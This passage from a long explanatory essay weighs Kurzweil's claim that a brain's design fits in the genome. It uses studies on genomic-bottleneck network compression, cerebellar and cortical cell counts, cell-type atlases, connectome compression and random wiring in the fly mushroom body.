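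An axon could use such addresses to navigate along the cells' family tree. In the model, the growth cone starts with its own neuron's profile as a template and moves toward tissue that matches it better. When no move improves the match, it switches to the profile of the mother cell, then to that of an earlier ancestor, and eventually follows another branch of the tree down to a living neuron. If two directions both improve the match, the axon branches. The family tree supplies the sequence of landmarks, so the genome doesn't have to encode each route separately.

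The researchers tested this by simulating axons in the mouse data. Some axons ended about 10 millimetres from their starting points, while axons simulated in shuffled data got no further than one or two cubes. Adding noise made little difference to the axons' paths. The connections from 500 simulated axons formed blocks that roughly matched known brain regions, although the simulation had no information about those regions.

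These results are good evidence that gene activity contains enough information to guide axons, but much weaker evidence that real axons navigate this way. Kerstjens and colleagues inferred the family tree from gene activity without observing cell divisions, and their simulated axons grew through the brain of a four-week-old mouse, though the main wiring forms before birth. They compared the results with anatomy only in broad terms, not with a measured connectome. Growth cones adjust which proteins they make along the way, but nobody had systematically tested whether they can return to the profiles of their ancestors. The simulation of dividing cells also chose the changes at random, so it doesn't show that a real system of gene control could reliably produce billions of distinct addresses.

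### Predicting real wiring from gene activity

If gene profiles determine wiring, it should be possible to predict which neurons connect from their gene activity. Qiao (2024), in *Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling*, borrowed a method from websites that recommend films. Such a system describes each viewer and each film by a few numbers, and predicts a high rating when the two sets of numbers match. In the version for neurons, sending neurons take the place of viewers and receiving neurons take the place of films:

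predicted connection = (xA)(yB)ᵀ

Here x and y are the gene profiles of the two neurons, and the tables A and B convert each profile into a short list of numbers. Multiplying A by Bᵀ gives a table of gene interactions much like O, so the model is closely related to the genetic connectome.

Qiao applied the model to the mouse retina, where bipolar cells pass signals from the light-sensitive cells to ganglion cells, whose axons leave the eye. Two numbers per cell type were enough to predict most of the connections. The first separated cells that meet in the middle of a particular layer from those that meet near its edges, which roughly corresponds to brief and sustained responses to light. The second separated the layer's inner and outer halves, which correspond to responses to a light coming on or going off. The model used no information about these functions. Its predictions had a correlation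 of 0.83 with the wiring data, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and missed only 9 of 115 connections.

Qiao calculated the correlation after fitting the final model to the same data, so it may overstate how well the model predicts new connections. The two conversion tables contained about 29,000 adjustable numbers, for only 300 pairs of cell types. The fitting method penalised large values, which reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it. A fairer test used ten ganglion cell types whose partners nobody had mapped. The predictions for eight of them were consistent with how those cells respond to light, but this is a loose check because several types of bipolar cell carry each kind of response.

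Qiao also estimated the connection between two cell types from how much their branches overlap in depth, rather than by counting synapses. The model therefore shows that genes predict which layer a cell's branches occupy, but gives less evidence about which neighbours in that layer the cell connects to.

Predictions for single neurons were much worse. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, Qiao tried to predict electrical connections, in which channels join two cells directly, from the activity of 18 genes for the channel proteins. Given one connected pair and one unconnected pair of touching neurons, the model ranked the connected pair higher about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An earlier version of the genetic connectome model scored almost the same. The proteins that form a channel may not be the ones that select the partner, so this result doesn't refute the idea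 of matching labels. But nobody can yet predict even a worm's wiring from its gene activity with much accuracy.

### Passing a network through a smaller one

Rules that produce plausible wiring may still produce a brain that does nothing useful. A newly hatched turtle heads for the sea, and a young spider can build a web, so some genomes must contain rules for circuits that work with little or no practice. Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to investigate how short such rules could be. In these programs, simple units represent neurons, and adjustable numbers called weights represent synapse strengths. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the program's errors.

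Their method uses a large network that performs a task and a small network that stands in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely representing the molecules on its surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input, and its output is the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation:

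1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the output of the small network, and return to step 1.

They repeated this 500 times. The small network has far too few adjustable numbers to copy every weight, so each round discards whatever doesn't fit a simple pattern. Over many rounds the large network settles on weights that both perform well and follow from short rules. In mathematical terms, the goal is to minimise

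J = E₀ + λH

where E₀ is the large network's error before any further training, H is the size of the small network, and λ determines how much size counts against it. In practice the researchers chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

In the digit task, the large network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image), 800 hidden units and 10 outputs (one for each digit). Ten bits were enough to label any unit, and a pixel's label encoded its position. The small networks had 1,973 adjustable numbers in total, compared with 636,010 in the large one. With the weights they generated, the large network recognised 94 percent of new digits before any further training. With ordinary training it reached 98 percent.

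| Task | Large network | Small networks | Compression | Score at the start | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146 times | 72% | 89% |
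| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. The digit task also has ten categories, so random guessing is right 10 percent of the time in both. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its score fell to 10 percent. The small networks had therefore captured which units should connect strongly, not just what typical weights look like.

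Networks that played video games still worked after even more compression. In the shooting game *BeamRider*, a network with 3.3 million weights still began with a nearly full score after being compressed about 3,500-fold, to roughly 900 numbers. *Space Invaders* gave similar results. But in *BeamRider*, a network with random weights already scored about half as much as one with ordinary training.

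In a harder task, a network had to make a simulated cheetah run. The researchers reported good results when they compressed this network by a factor of just 4.9, and somewhat worse results at higher compression. The ratio is low mainly because the original network had only 6,092 adjustable values. The compressed version had about 1,200, which is more than the shooting game needed. Compression ratios depend heavily on how many unneeded values the original network had, so the number of values left after compression is a better guide to how much information a skill requires.

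The codes are short compared with the estimated 60 million bytes of functional DNA in the human genome. If each number takes 4 bytes, the digit code takes about 8,000 bytes and the best photograph code takes about 60,000, or a thousandth of the DNA figure. These sizes exclude the design of the large network, which the researchers supplied. The photograph network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so much of its repetition was built in before compression began.

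The method could in principle extend to very large networks. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the smallest possible code grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten billion neurons, about as many as Shuvaev and colleagues assume for the human cortex, would need labels of 34 digits. This is only the minimum needed to give every pair of neurons some connection strength, and it is unknown how much larger the code would have to be for the network to do something useful.

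### What the compressed networks failed to do

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would extract general knowledge about images. They used the code for handwritten digits to start a network that had to recognise clothing. The network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that digits are so simple that a network can recognise them with tricks that work only for digits.

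The code for photographs transferred better. It worked as well as the full set of trained weights as a starting point for learning to read house numbers, with 92 times fewer values. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple image features. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for uncompressed weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. This fits biologists' observation that early visual systems are similar across animal species, while later stages are more specialised.

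Compression also helped the simulated cheetah. Networks with ordinary training often made it move in odd ways, such as sliding on its back, while the compressed networks made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. A short code may have no room for solutions that depend on incidental details of one environment.

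On photographs, compression gave the network a higher starting score but didn't make it learn any faster. When the researchers shifted the learning curves to account for this difference, the curves for the compressed and uncompressed networks matched. A genome that worked this way would give an animal skills at birth without making it a better learner.

The experiments differ most seriously from biology in their training method. In each round, the small network learned directly from weights that the large network had acquired through practice, as if a parent's experience rewrote the DNA it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues describe this as a form of Lamarckian evolution and acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. They also used gradients, which indicate how to change each number to reduce the error, whereas natural selection works only through differences in how many offspring animals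 leave. The experiments therefore show that short codes for these tasks exist, but not how hard it would be for evolution, or an engineer without gradients, to find them.

### Rules closer to biology

Barabási and colleagues tried to make the rules more like those of development. They kept the formula from the genetic connectome but allowed genes to be active to any degree, so that they could train the two tables with gradients. At each step they generated the weights from the tables, measured the errors, changed the tables and threw the weights away, so everything the large network learned was stored in the tables.

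In its plain form, this method saved very little space. A simple digit recogniser with 7,840 weights needed nine genes to match its usual accuracy of 93 percent, and at that size the code had 90 percent as many numbers as the network. With one gene, its accuracy was nearly 25 percent. The profile table again kept the code large, because every pixel needed its own row.

The researchers then let position determine the profiles. They arranged the neurons on a grid and made each gene most active at one point, with its activity fading with distance, like the concentration of a chemical spreading through tissue. Each gene requires three numbers, two for the location of its peak and one for its width. The size of the code now depends on the number of genes and layers, not the number of neurons. A two-layer digit-recognition network passed 80 percent accuracy with a code of roughly 150 numbers, about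 4,000 times smaller than its weights. Shuvaev and colleagues had reached 79 percent on a similar network with a code 1,038 times smaller than the weights.

However, Barabási and colleagues tested a compression method with no biological basis, which builds the weights by combining a fixed set of random patterns. On the two-layer network, it did about as well as the spatial genes. Much of the extreme compression therefore seems to reflect how easy handwritten digits are to recognize. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, a different network with spatial genes got only 52.5 percent right with a code seven times smaller than its weights. That was still slightly better than the 50.6 percent of a standard network with the same number of adjustable values.

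In their other experiment, which bears on the failure to speed up learning, they selected codes whose networks performed well after two small steps of training, rather than at birth. The task was to tell five unfamiliar handwritten characters apart after seeing one example of each. An uncompressed network got 89.5 percent right, one with a code 10 times smaller than its weights got 90.5 percent, and one with a code 1,000 times smaller got 83.2 percent. The uncompressed network peaked sooner during selection but, unlike the others, then overfitted and got worse. So a short code can prepare a network to learn, at least when codes are selected for that.

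*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to pass learning rules through a genomic bottleneck ran into difficulty because it had to optimise the genomic code and the learning together. It also tested 50,000 networks grown by simulated development, and found that the benefit of letting connections change with experience depended mainly on how well the changes suited the network's structure.

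Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, used simulated evolution instead of gradients. They evolved a short code, in the form of a small network that generates the wiring of a larger one from the positions of its neurons and the animal's age. The larger network controlled a simulated animal, loosely based on a young fish, that had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light while its brain grew. Codes selected at only one age generally failed at others. When codes were selected for performance at three ages, the animals often behaved well at the ages in between too, even though their wiring changed considerably. This shows that evolution can find short codes for simple behaviours without gradients. But the researchers specified when each neuron appeared and where it went, so the code had to supply only the connections.

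### Repeated modules and the spider's web

Kurzweil expects a few megabytes to be enough to build a brain because a short rule can repeat a small circuit as often as needed. Shuvaev and colleagues agree that repetition saves a great deal of information, but point out that identical modules "cannot directly encode more specialized knowledge", such as a spider's knowledge of how to build a web or a rat's knowledge that the smell of a fox means danger.

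A network of identical modules can be described by one module, the number of copies and a rule for connecting them. Increasing the number of copies from a thousand to a billion makes the network a million times larger but adds only about 20 bits to the description. Those bits are too few to hold instructions for building a spider's web. If a spider's brain encodes how to anchor the first thread and what to do next, that information must be either in the module, and therefore in every copy, or in differences between the modules or their connections.

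Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested a network with both repetition and variation. It was a chain of modules with identical internal wiring and 20 to 80 units each. The network received a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, it had to report whether the number of ones among the last *n* digits was odd or even, for every *n* from 2 up to a limit. In the other, it had to report whether the latest digit matched the one *n* steps earlier. Whenever the network got more than 98 percent right, the researchers added another copy of the module and raised the limit by one, eventually reaching 40.

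Members of the team had earlier found that they could copy the inside of a module unchanged, but that the links from one module to the next had to vary. Training each link separately adds 6,400 weights for every new module of 80 units. The 2026 study instead used a small network, with three layers of 16 units, to calculate the strength of each link from the numbers identifying the two units and the module. This network's size stayed almost constant as the chain of modules grew.

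The links it produced varied only slightly. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct most of the variation across 30 modules, compared with more than 25 for directly trained links. With small modules, the network also better withstood random changes to its links. The success was partly due to gradient training, and some runs stalled for a while before making progress. Each module's outputs also needed separate training, so the finished network's abilities weren't entirely innate. Still, the experiment suggests a plausible compromise in which a genome repeats the module exactly and uses a little extra code to specify how the copies differ.

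The functional genome limits how much innate knowledge such a code could hold. Within that limit, the amount of genetic information needed depends on the behaviour. If an animal already has a circuit that detects a smell and another that produces fear, connecting them may take only a few changes in surface proteins. In the fly experiment, a similar change made a pheromone that normally discourages courtship encourage it. Web-building probably needs more information, since it involves a long series of actions that depend on one another. Nobody has measured how many bytes it requires, and the codes for digits and games are a poor guide.

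Natural selection can favor such innate knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated a population in which an animal's chance of survival depended on its performance at each age. Within several dozen generations, animals with good innate performance replaced those that had to learn everything. The researchers acknowledge that their model is too simple to explain why many mammals are born helpless, but even helpless newborns can inherit a great deal. Rat pups' brains start to map the space around them when the pups first leave the nest. The ability to make this map is innate, though its contents come from experience.

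This limits Kurzweil's argument from repetition. Repetition can explain the number of connections in a brain, but not what a spider knows about webs or how a rat's brain comes to map space. An engineer who understood the repeated module perfectly would still have to find the parts of the design that aren't repeated, or build a machine that could learn to work without them.

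## How far brain circuits repeat

If brains repeat their circuits, a genome can specify them with much less information. Kurzweil's two main examples of repeated circuits are the cerebellum and the cortex. He gave a number of copies for each, so his claims can be checked against anatomists' cell counts.

### The cerebellum

The surface of the cerebellum is a folded, three-layered sheet with much the same wiring throughout. Most signals arrive along mossy fibres, axons from many other parts of the brain, and reach granule cells, the tiny neurons that fill the bottom layer. A granule cell has about four dendrites, the branches that receive its signals. According to *Variations on the theme*, a paper on the cerebellum and emotion, each dendrite gets its input from a different mossy fibre. The granule cell's axon rises to the top layer and runs sideways through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites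 of many Purkinje cells, typically forming one synapse with each.

Purkinje cells form a single row in the middle layer, and their axons carry the sheet's output. Each also receives a second kind of input, a climbing fibre from the brainstem. Only one climbing fibre connects to each Purkinje cell, as *Transcriptome programs involved in the development and structure of the cerebellum* notes. Most of the remaining cells are inhibitory, meaning they make their targets less likely to fire. Golgi cells inhibit granule cells, while stellate and basket cells inhibit Purkinje cells.

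That makes five types of neuron, one more than Kurzweil counted. *A Focus on the Cerebellum* lists a sixth, the unipolar brush cell, which may amplify signals from mossy fibres. *Focusing on the Emerging Role of Kainate Receptors* adds Lugaro cells, and *In Search of Molecular Markers for Cerebellar Neurons* adds candelabrum cells, bringing the total to eight. That is still a short list, and the last paper calls the circuit relatively simple compared with that of the cerebral cortex.

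Cells of the same type are also less alike than a list of types suggests. In *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types*, Kozareva, Martin and colleagues (2021) measured gene activity in single cells across the mouse cerebellum. Purkinje cells differed considerably between regions, especially towards the back. Within several other types, cells varied continuously instead of falling into separate groups.

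Kurzweil's number of copies is further off than his number of types. In 2010 he wrote that the cerebellum's module repeats "about ten billion times". Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report an average of 28 million Purkinje cells in the cerebellums of 19 men. The other adult counts that Fichtl, Büttner and colleagues (2018) collected in *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* imply 22 to 31 million. Purkinje cells are the only cells that send signals out, and a module that includes one can't recur more often than they do, so ten billion is about 360 times too high.

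Granule cells are numerous enough for ten billion modules, but their number is uncertain. Walløe and colleagues give 109 billion for the cerebellum alone. That is more than the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, which comes from a different counting method. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the 86 billion is an average from only four brains. If 109 billion is right, there are about 3,900 granule cells for each Purkinje cell.

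A group of one Purkinje cell and 3,900 granule cells still isn't a self-contained module. Nearly all of a Purkinje cell's 200,000 or so synapses come from different granule cells, so it receives input from roughly 50 times as many granule cells as the group contains. Neighbouring circuits therefore overlap heavily, and the sheet can't be divided into separate copies. The cerebellum doesn't grow by adding finished copies either. About 85 percent of the granule cells form after birth, and their number per Purkinje cell rises from about 480 in the first month to 2,700 in the eleventh.

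None of this makes the cerebellum's design much longer, since a repeat count takes only a few dozen bits. Kurzweil was right that a few cell types and a few rules cover an enormous number of neurons. But the rules describe how to fill a sheet with neurons, and the result is not ten billion identical units.

### Columns and layers in the cortex

Kurzweil made a stronger claim about the neocortex. On the website for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, he describes its "uniformity in structure, appearance, and method". Many neuroscientists have held some version of this view. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, but when it went in at a slant, what they responded to changed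 along the way. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns, and later proposed that these contain narrower "minicolumns" of about 100 neurons, with much the same circuit throughout the cortex.

In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a design for that circuit, which they called the canonical microcircuit. They recorded from neurons in the cat's visual cortex and found that they could model the responses with three connected groups: excitatory neurons in the upper layers, excitatory neurons in the lower layers, and inhibitory neurons. Signals from outside the cortex are fairly weak. Loops among the excitatory neurons amplify them, while the inhibitory neurons limit the activity.

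Kurzweil's module is about the size of a minicolumn. The 300 million modules of 100 neurons that he described to Fortune would contain 30 billion neurons. Walløe and colleagues put the average number of cortical neurons at about 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cerebral cortex with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion. Kurzweil's total is high for a typical person but within the range Walløe and colleagues found. His earlier figure of a billion modules is harder to defend, because it leaves only 10 to 23 neurons for each module, a circuit that he called considerably more complex than the cerebellum's.

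| Kurzweil's claim | Measured number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum: 10 billion modules (2010) | 28 million Purkinje cells | about 360 modules per Purkinje cell |
| Cortex: 1 billion modules (2010) | 10 to 23 billion neurons | 10 to 23 neurons per module |
| Cortex: 300 million modules of 100 neurons (2013) | 10 to 23 billion neurons | 34 to 77 neurons per module |

The later figure is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the modules exist. Dividing 20 billion neurons by 100 gives 200 million groups whether or not those groups are real units that all work the same way.

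The best evidence for a shared plan comes from cell types. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) reviewed how neurons connect across the cortex in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, and concluded that different areas and different mammal species largely share the same broad components and patterns of connection. For example, one class of inhibitory neuron targets the cell bodies of nearby pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, another targets the far ends of their dendrites, and a third mainly inhibits other inhibitory neurons. A complete reconstruction of one column in the mouse's touch area showed a similar inhibitory circuit in every layer.

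But researchers keep revising the diagram of that plan. In the classical version, signals arrive in layer 4, pass to layer 3 and then to layer 5, and many leave the cortex from there. Researchers have since found strong direct connections from layer 4 to layer 5 and from layer 5 back up to layers 2 and 3. Signals from the thalamus, the main relay into the cortex, can also activate layer 5 without passing through layer 4. Granier and colleagues now describe parallel and looping pathways instead of a single sequence.

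### Evidence against a uniform cortex

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research in *The cortical column* (2005) and concluded that cortical columns may have no function. Their main evidence came from the visual cortex, where neurons that prefer the left or right eye often form alternating stripes. Only some species have these stripes, and nobody had found a visual ability that depends on them. The stripes also vary among members of one species, and even within one animal's visual cortex. Horton and Adams thought researchers would have to describe each area's circuits separately.

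Their argument is strongest against columns as the units of computation. It doesn't rule out a shared circuit, since neurons could follow the same connection rules across a sheet that isn't divided into modules, as they do in the cerebellum.

Areas of the cortex also differ in their cellular makeup. Walløe and colleagues report that a cubic centimetre of cortex holds about 36 million neurons in the frontal lobe and nearly 70 million in the occipital lobe, which handles vision. The occipital cortex is thinner, so the number of neurons beneath each patch of surface differs less. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* likewise divides the mouse cortex into zones with different numbers of neurons. In mice, gene activity varies greatly between areas in excitatory neurons but little in inhibitory ones.

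Kurzweil holds that the modules form a hierarchy that each person builds through experience. Granier and colleagues cite a study that scored the long-range connections between areas of the mouse cortex at 19 percent, on a scale from 0 percent for a random arrangement to 100 percent for a perfect hierarchy. This gives Kurzweil's claim little support, though a hierarchy of learned patterns wouldn't have to match how the areas are connected.

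The evidence supports the view that areas of the neocortex share broad cell types and a local wiring plan, with adjustments in each area. Kurzweil makes a stronger claim, that the whole neocortex runs "the same algorithm." He supports it partly with cases in which one area takes over the work of another, such as visual cortex that processes language in people born blind (discussed in a later section). Similar wiring alone can't establish his claim, because two circuits with the same wiring diagram can compute different things if their synapses differ in strength.

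### Thousands of cell types

Cell atlases published in 2023 let researchers compare the cortex with the rest of the brain. To build one, researchers isolate single cells or their nuclei, measure which genes are active in each, and use a computer to group similar cells into clusters. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about 4 million cells from the mouse brain into 34 classes, which split into 338 subclasses and then 5,322 clusters. In the same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues grouped more than 3 million nuclei from the brains of three people into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters.

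These numbers depend on where researchers draw the line between clusters. The two teams sampled and grouped their cells differently, so the lower human total doesn't mean that human brains are simpler. A cluster is also not necessarily a cell type with its own function. Still, both atlases make it hard to describe a whole brain as one or two modules and an instruction to repeat them.

Much of the variety in neuron types lies below the cortex. Yao and colleagues found that the upper parts of the mouse brain, including the cortex, have relatively few types of neuron, which differ sharply. The lower parts, such as the hypothalamus, have many more types, which are closely similar. An earlier atlas from the same institute divided the cells of the mouse cortex and hippocampus together into fewer than 400 clusters. Siletti and colleagues also reported high diversity in the human midbrain and hindbrain.

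Regions below the cortex control breathing, sleep, hunger, fear and much other behaviour an animal needs from birth. Each of these functions needs its own circuits, and there is little reason for those circuits to resemble each other. Kurzweil's 2002 picture of hundreds of differently designed regions fits the atlases better than his later emphasis on a single cortical module. Emulating a whole brain would require reproducing the regions below the cortex too, though someone who wants only to borrow the cortex's way of learning might be able to ignore most of them.

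### The fly's visual system

The clearest case of a repeated circuit is in the fruit fly. Its compound eye has about 800 lenses, each pointing in a slightly different direction. Each lens has a column of neurons behind it that processes the light from that direction, and more than a dozen types of neuron occur almost exactly once in each column.

Shin-ya Takemura and colleagues compared seven neighbouring columns in *Synaptic circuits and their variations within different columns in the visual system of Drosophila* (2015). They traced the neurons synapse by synapse with an electron microscope and worked out the circuit that all seven columns shared. Less than 1 percent of the contacts departed from that circuit. The columns varied in how many synapses made up a given connection, but hardly at all in which types of neuron connected to which.

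Even here, a single module doesn't describe the whole system. In *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025), Aljoscha Nern and colleagues sorted the roughly 53,000 neurons behind one eye of a male fly into more than 700 types. Many types have far fewer cells than there are columns, and their branches reach across many columns to combine information from a wider part of the scene. A table of the wiring behind this one eye, with one bit for each possible pairing of 700 types, would take about 60,000 bytes, twice what Kurzweil allowed for the human cerebellum. The table would compress, since most of its entries are zeros.

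The fly's columns probably repeat so exactly because they all do the same job. An edge or a movement looks much the same wherever it appears in the scene, so the same circuit can be used at every position, like a filter in a convolutional network. The cortex handles touch, speech and planning as well as vision, and its areas may have less in common.

### How far real wiring compresses

If a brain consists largely of repeated circuits, a compression program should be able to shrink its connectome. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, tested this on the wiring of several small animals. Their program searches for motifs, which are patterns of connection among three to five neurons, and replaces a group of neurons that forms a motif with a single symbol. The compressed description must also include the motif itself and how each copy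 connects to its surroundings, so a replacement helps only if it makes the whole description shorter. The program can also save space more simply, by using the fact that some neurons have many more connections than others and that connections often run in both directions.

| Connectome | Neurons | Connections | Plain list (bits) | Total saving | Saving from motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 309 | 2,955 | about 19,000 | 11% | 1.5% |
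| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2,952 | 110,140 | about 850,000 | 18% | 3.4% |
| Adult fly, right antennal lobe (smell) | 761 | 36,901 | about 200,000 | 38% | 0.03% |
| Adult fly, right mushroom body (learning) | 4,513 | 247,863 | about 1.9 million | 22% | 0.7% |

The list sizes are calculated from the numbers of neurons and connections, assuming the connections are random. Bénichou and colleagues could compress every connectome they tested, so none of them is random. But the savings were modest, and small repeated circuits accounted for little of them. In the antennal lobe, these circuits saved only 61 bits out of 76,000.

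This falls far short of the compression that Kurzweil's argument needs, though the test is a hard one for his view. The program had no information about the neurons' positions or types, and it couldn't look for motifs larger than five neurons. The adult data also left out the visual columns, where repetition is strongest. Most importantly, the compression was lossless, so the program had to record even the connections formed by chance, which a genome doesn't specify. Bénichou and colleagues say a method that allowed some loss would be more appropriate, but it would require deciding which differences between two wiring diagrams matter.

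They also suggest that the compressibility reflects the genomic bottleneck. That seems doubtful for animals this small. The fruit fly's genome has at least 140 million base pairs, which can hold 280 million bits, more than 300 times as many as the plain list for the larva's brain takes up. The regularities more likely come from how neurons grow or what the circuits do.

### Whether every neuron is unique

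Myers agreed with Kurzweil that the cortex has similar elements "repeated over and over again". But he denied that this makes the cortex simple, because each pyramidal neuron is "as unique as a snowflake". In his view, the differences between neurons matter, and the genome doesn't specify them.

In the introduction to *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil compares the brain to a forest. Every tree and every branch is different, but he argues that someone who started by cataloguing branches would never understand forests. It works better to identify the recurring patterns and the range of random variation in each. He concludes that a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex.

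Kurzweil has the stronger argument about description length. A rule such as "grow between five and eight main dendrites, at random angles" is equally short for one neuron or ten billion, even though no two of the neurons will look alike. Myers's own point that the genome doesn't specify these differences supports Kurzweil's argument, because real brains develop from that genome.

The reply works less well when the differences follow a pattern. Granier and colleagues describe pyramidal neurons in the mouse's visual cortex that belong to one type by their genes but send their axons to different sets of areas. Cells that project to one particular area have few connections with neighbours that project to another. A design that gave only the type and a range of random variation would mix these groups together, so it would need extra rules or a learning process to separate them. The regional differences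 among Purkinje cells may need extra rules too.

Such rules add to the design, but far less than describing every neuron would. The next section covers whether the remaining variation within a type affects what a circuit does.

### What repetition saves

Granier and colleagues propose to build models of the cortex from tables of cell types, and their example shows where the savings come from. It has 10 areas, each with 10 types of neuron and 100 neurons of each type, or 10,000 neurons in all. There are three ways to write down the wiring:

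- One bit for every possible connection between two neurons takes 100 million bits.
- A table that gives one of four connection patterns for each pair of types, in each pair of areas, takes 20,000 bits.
- If every pair of areas uses one of just four shared tables, the total falls to 1,000 bits.

(These totals come from the paper's formulas; the totals printed in the paper are larger.) The last description is 100,000 times shorter than the first, and it wouldn't get longer if each type had a million neurons instead of 100.

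For a whole brain, a table with one bit for each pairing of the 5,322 clusters in the mouse atlas would take about 3.5 million bytes, and one for the 3,313 human subclusters would take about 1.4 million. Both are much smaller than the genome's roughly 60 million bytes of functional DNA, so the claim that the design fits in the genome is compatible with thousands of cell types. Having that many types is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's claim that people can manage the design's complexity, because researchers have to find out what each type does and which entries in the table matter.

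A table of types also leaves out much of what makes a circuit work. It doesn't specify which of a million possible partners a neuron connects to. In the cortex, that depends partly on distance and partly on activity, since pyramidal neurons of the same type connect more often when they respond to similar stimuli. The table also omits the strengths of synapses, how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and how its synapses change with experience.

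Granier and colleagues had to supply these parts themselves. They built a small network with two types of neuron, two types of connection and three tables, and showed that it carries out backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. The tables are tiny, but the researchers designed the neurons and the learning rule to suit the task and left out inhibitory neurons. They think the properties of neurons and synapses are probably as important as the wiring.

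Kurzweil himself says that the neurons take up more of the brain's genetic information than the wiring does. Repetition lets a genome describe each type of neuron once, however many copies the brain contains, but it doesn't shorten that description.

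## Which wiring is random and whether it matters

Kurzweil argues that much of the brain's initial wiring is random, within limits set by the genome, and that an engineer can therefore ignore most of the detail. This argument conflates randomness, redundancy and degeneracy, which are three different properties of a circuit.

Randomness means that chance determines which connections a neuron forms among those the genome allows, for example among the cells its axon can reach. Redundancy means that a circuit has spare copies of its parts, so it keeps working after losing some. Degeneracy means that differently built circuits can do the same job, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time.

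None of these properties implies the others. The aircraft's spare engine is redundant, but engineers put it there deliberately. Something random in origin can also be irreplaceable. A computer may generate a password at random, but once an account uses that password, no other random string will open the account.

Random wiring takes up almost no room in a genome. A fruit fly has about 2,200 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, and each receives around five inputs, drawn from about 50 types of neuron. Listing those inputs for one side would take about 65,000 bits, far more than the rule "take about five inputs at random from those within reach."

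An engineer could copy the rule and let a computer make the random choices. This is safe only if another random draw would work as well as the one in the original brain, and that depends on the circuit. The Kenyon cells are a good place to start, because biologists long thought their inputs were completely random.

### What random wiring can do

Kenyon cells are neurons in the mushroom body, where a fly stores memories of smells. On each side of the brain, about 150 projection neurons carry smell signals there from an earlier stage of processing. A Kenyon cell's dendrites end in claws, and each claw grips a swelling on the axon of one projection neuron. The cell fires only if several of its inputs are active at once. A few dozen output neurons then collect the signals from all the Kenyon cells.

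Spreading a few inputs across many cells makes similar smells easier to tell apart. Suppose two smells each activate 10 of the 50 types of projection neuron and have 8 of those types in common, an overlap of 80 percent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each Kenyon cell samples three types and fires only if all three are active. A cell that fires for the first smell also fires for the second only if all three of its inputs are among the shared 8. The chance of that is (8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8), or 47 percent, so the overlap falls from 80 percent to 47 percent.

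The scheme works only if the cells sample different combinations, and random sampling is a simple way to achieve that. Fifty types allow 19,600 combinations of three. If each of 2,000 cells samples three types at random, about nine in ten will have a combination that no other cell has.

The theorists David Marr and James Albus proposed a similar scheme for the cerebellum around 1970, with mossy fibres as the inputs and granule cells in the role of the Kenyon cells. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver simulated this part of the cerebellum in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation in feedforward networks* (2017) and measured how quickly a program learned to sort the resulting activity patterns. They found that separating overlapping patterns required sparse connections, with only a few inputs to each granule cell. If every cell had many inputs, the cells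 would share most of them and respond alike.

So each cell needs the right number of inputs, even if chance determines which ones it gets. Flies seem to control this number during development. In *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, researchers changed the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells. The number of claws per Kenyon cell stayed within its usual range, and the projection neurons adjusted their axons to match.

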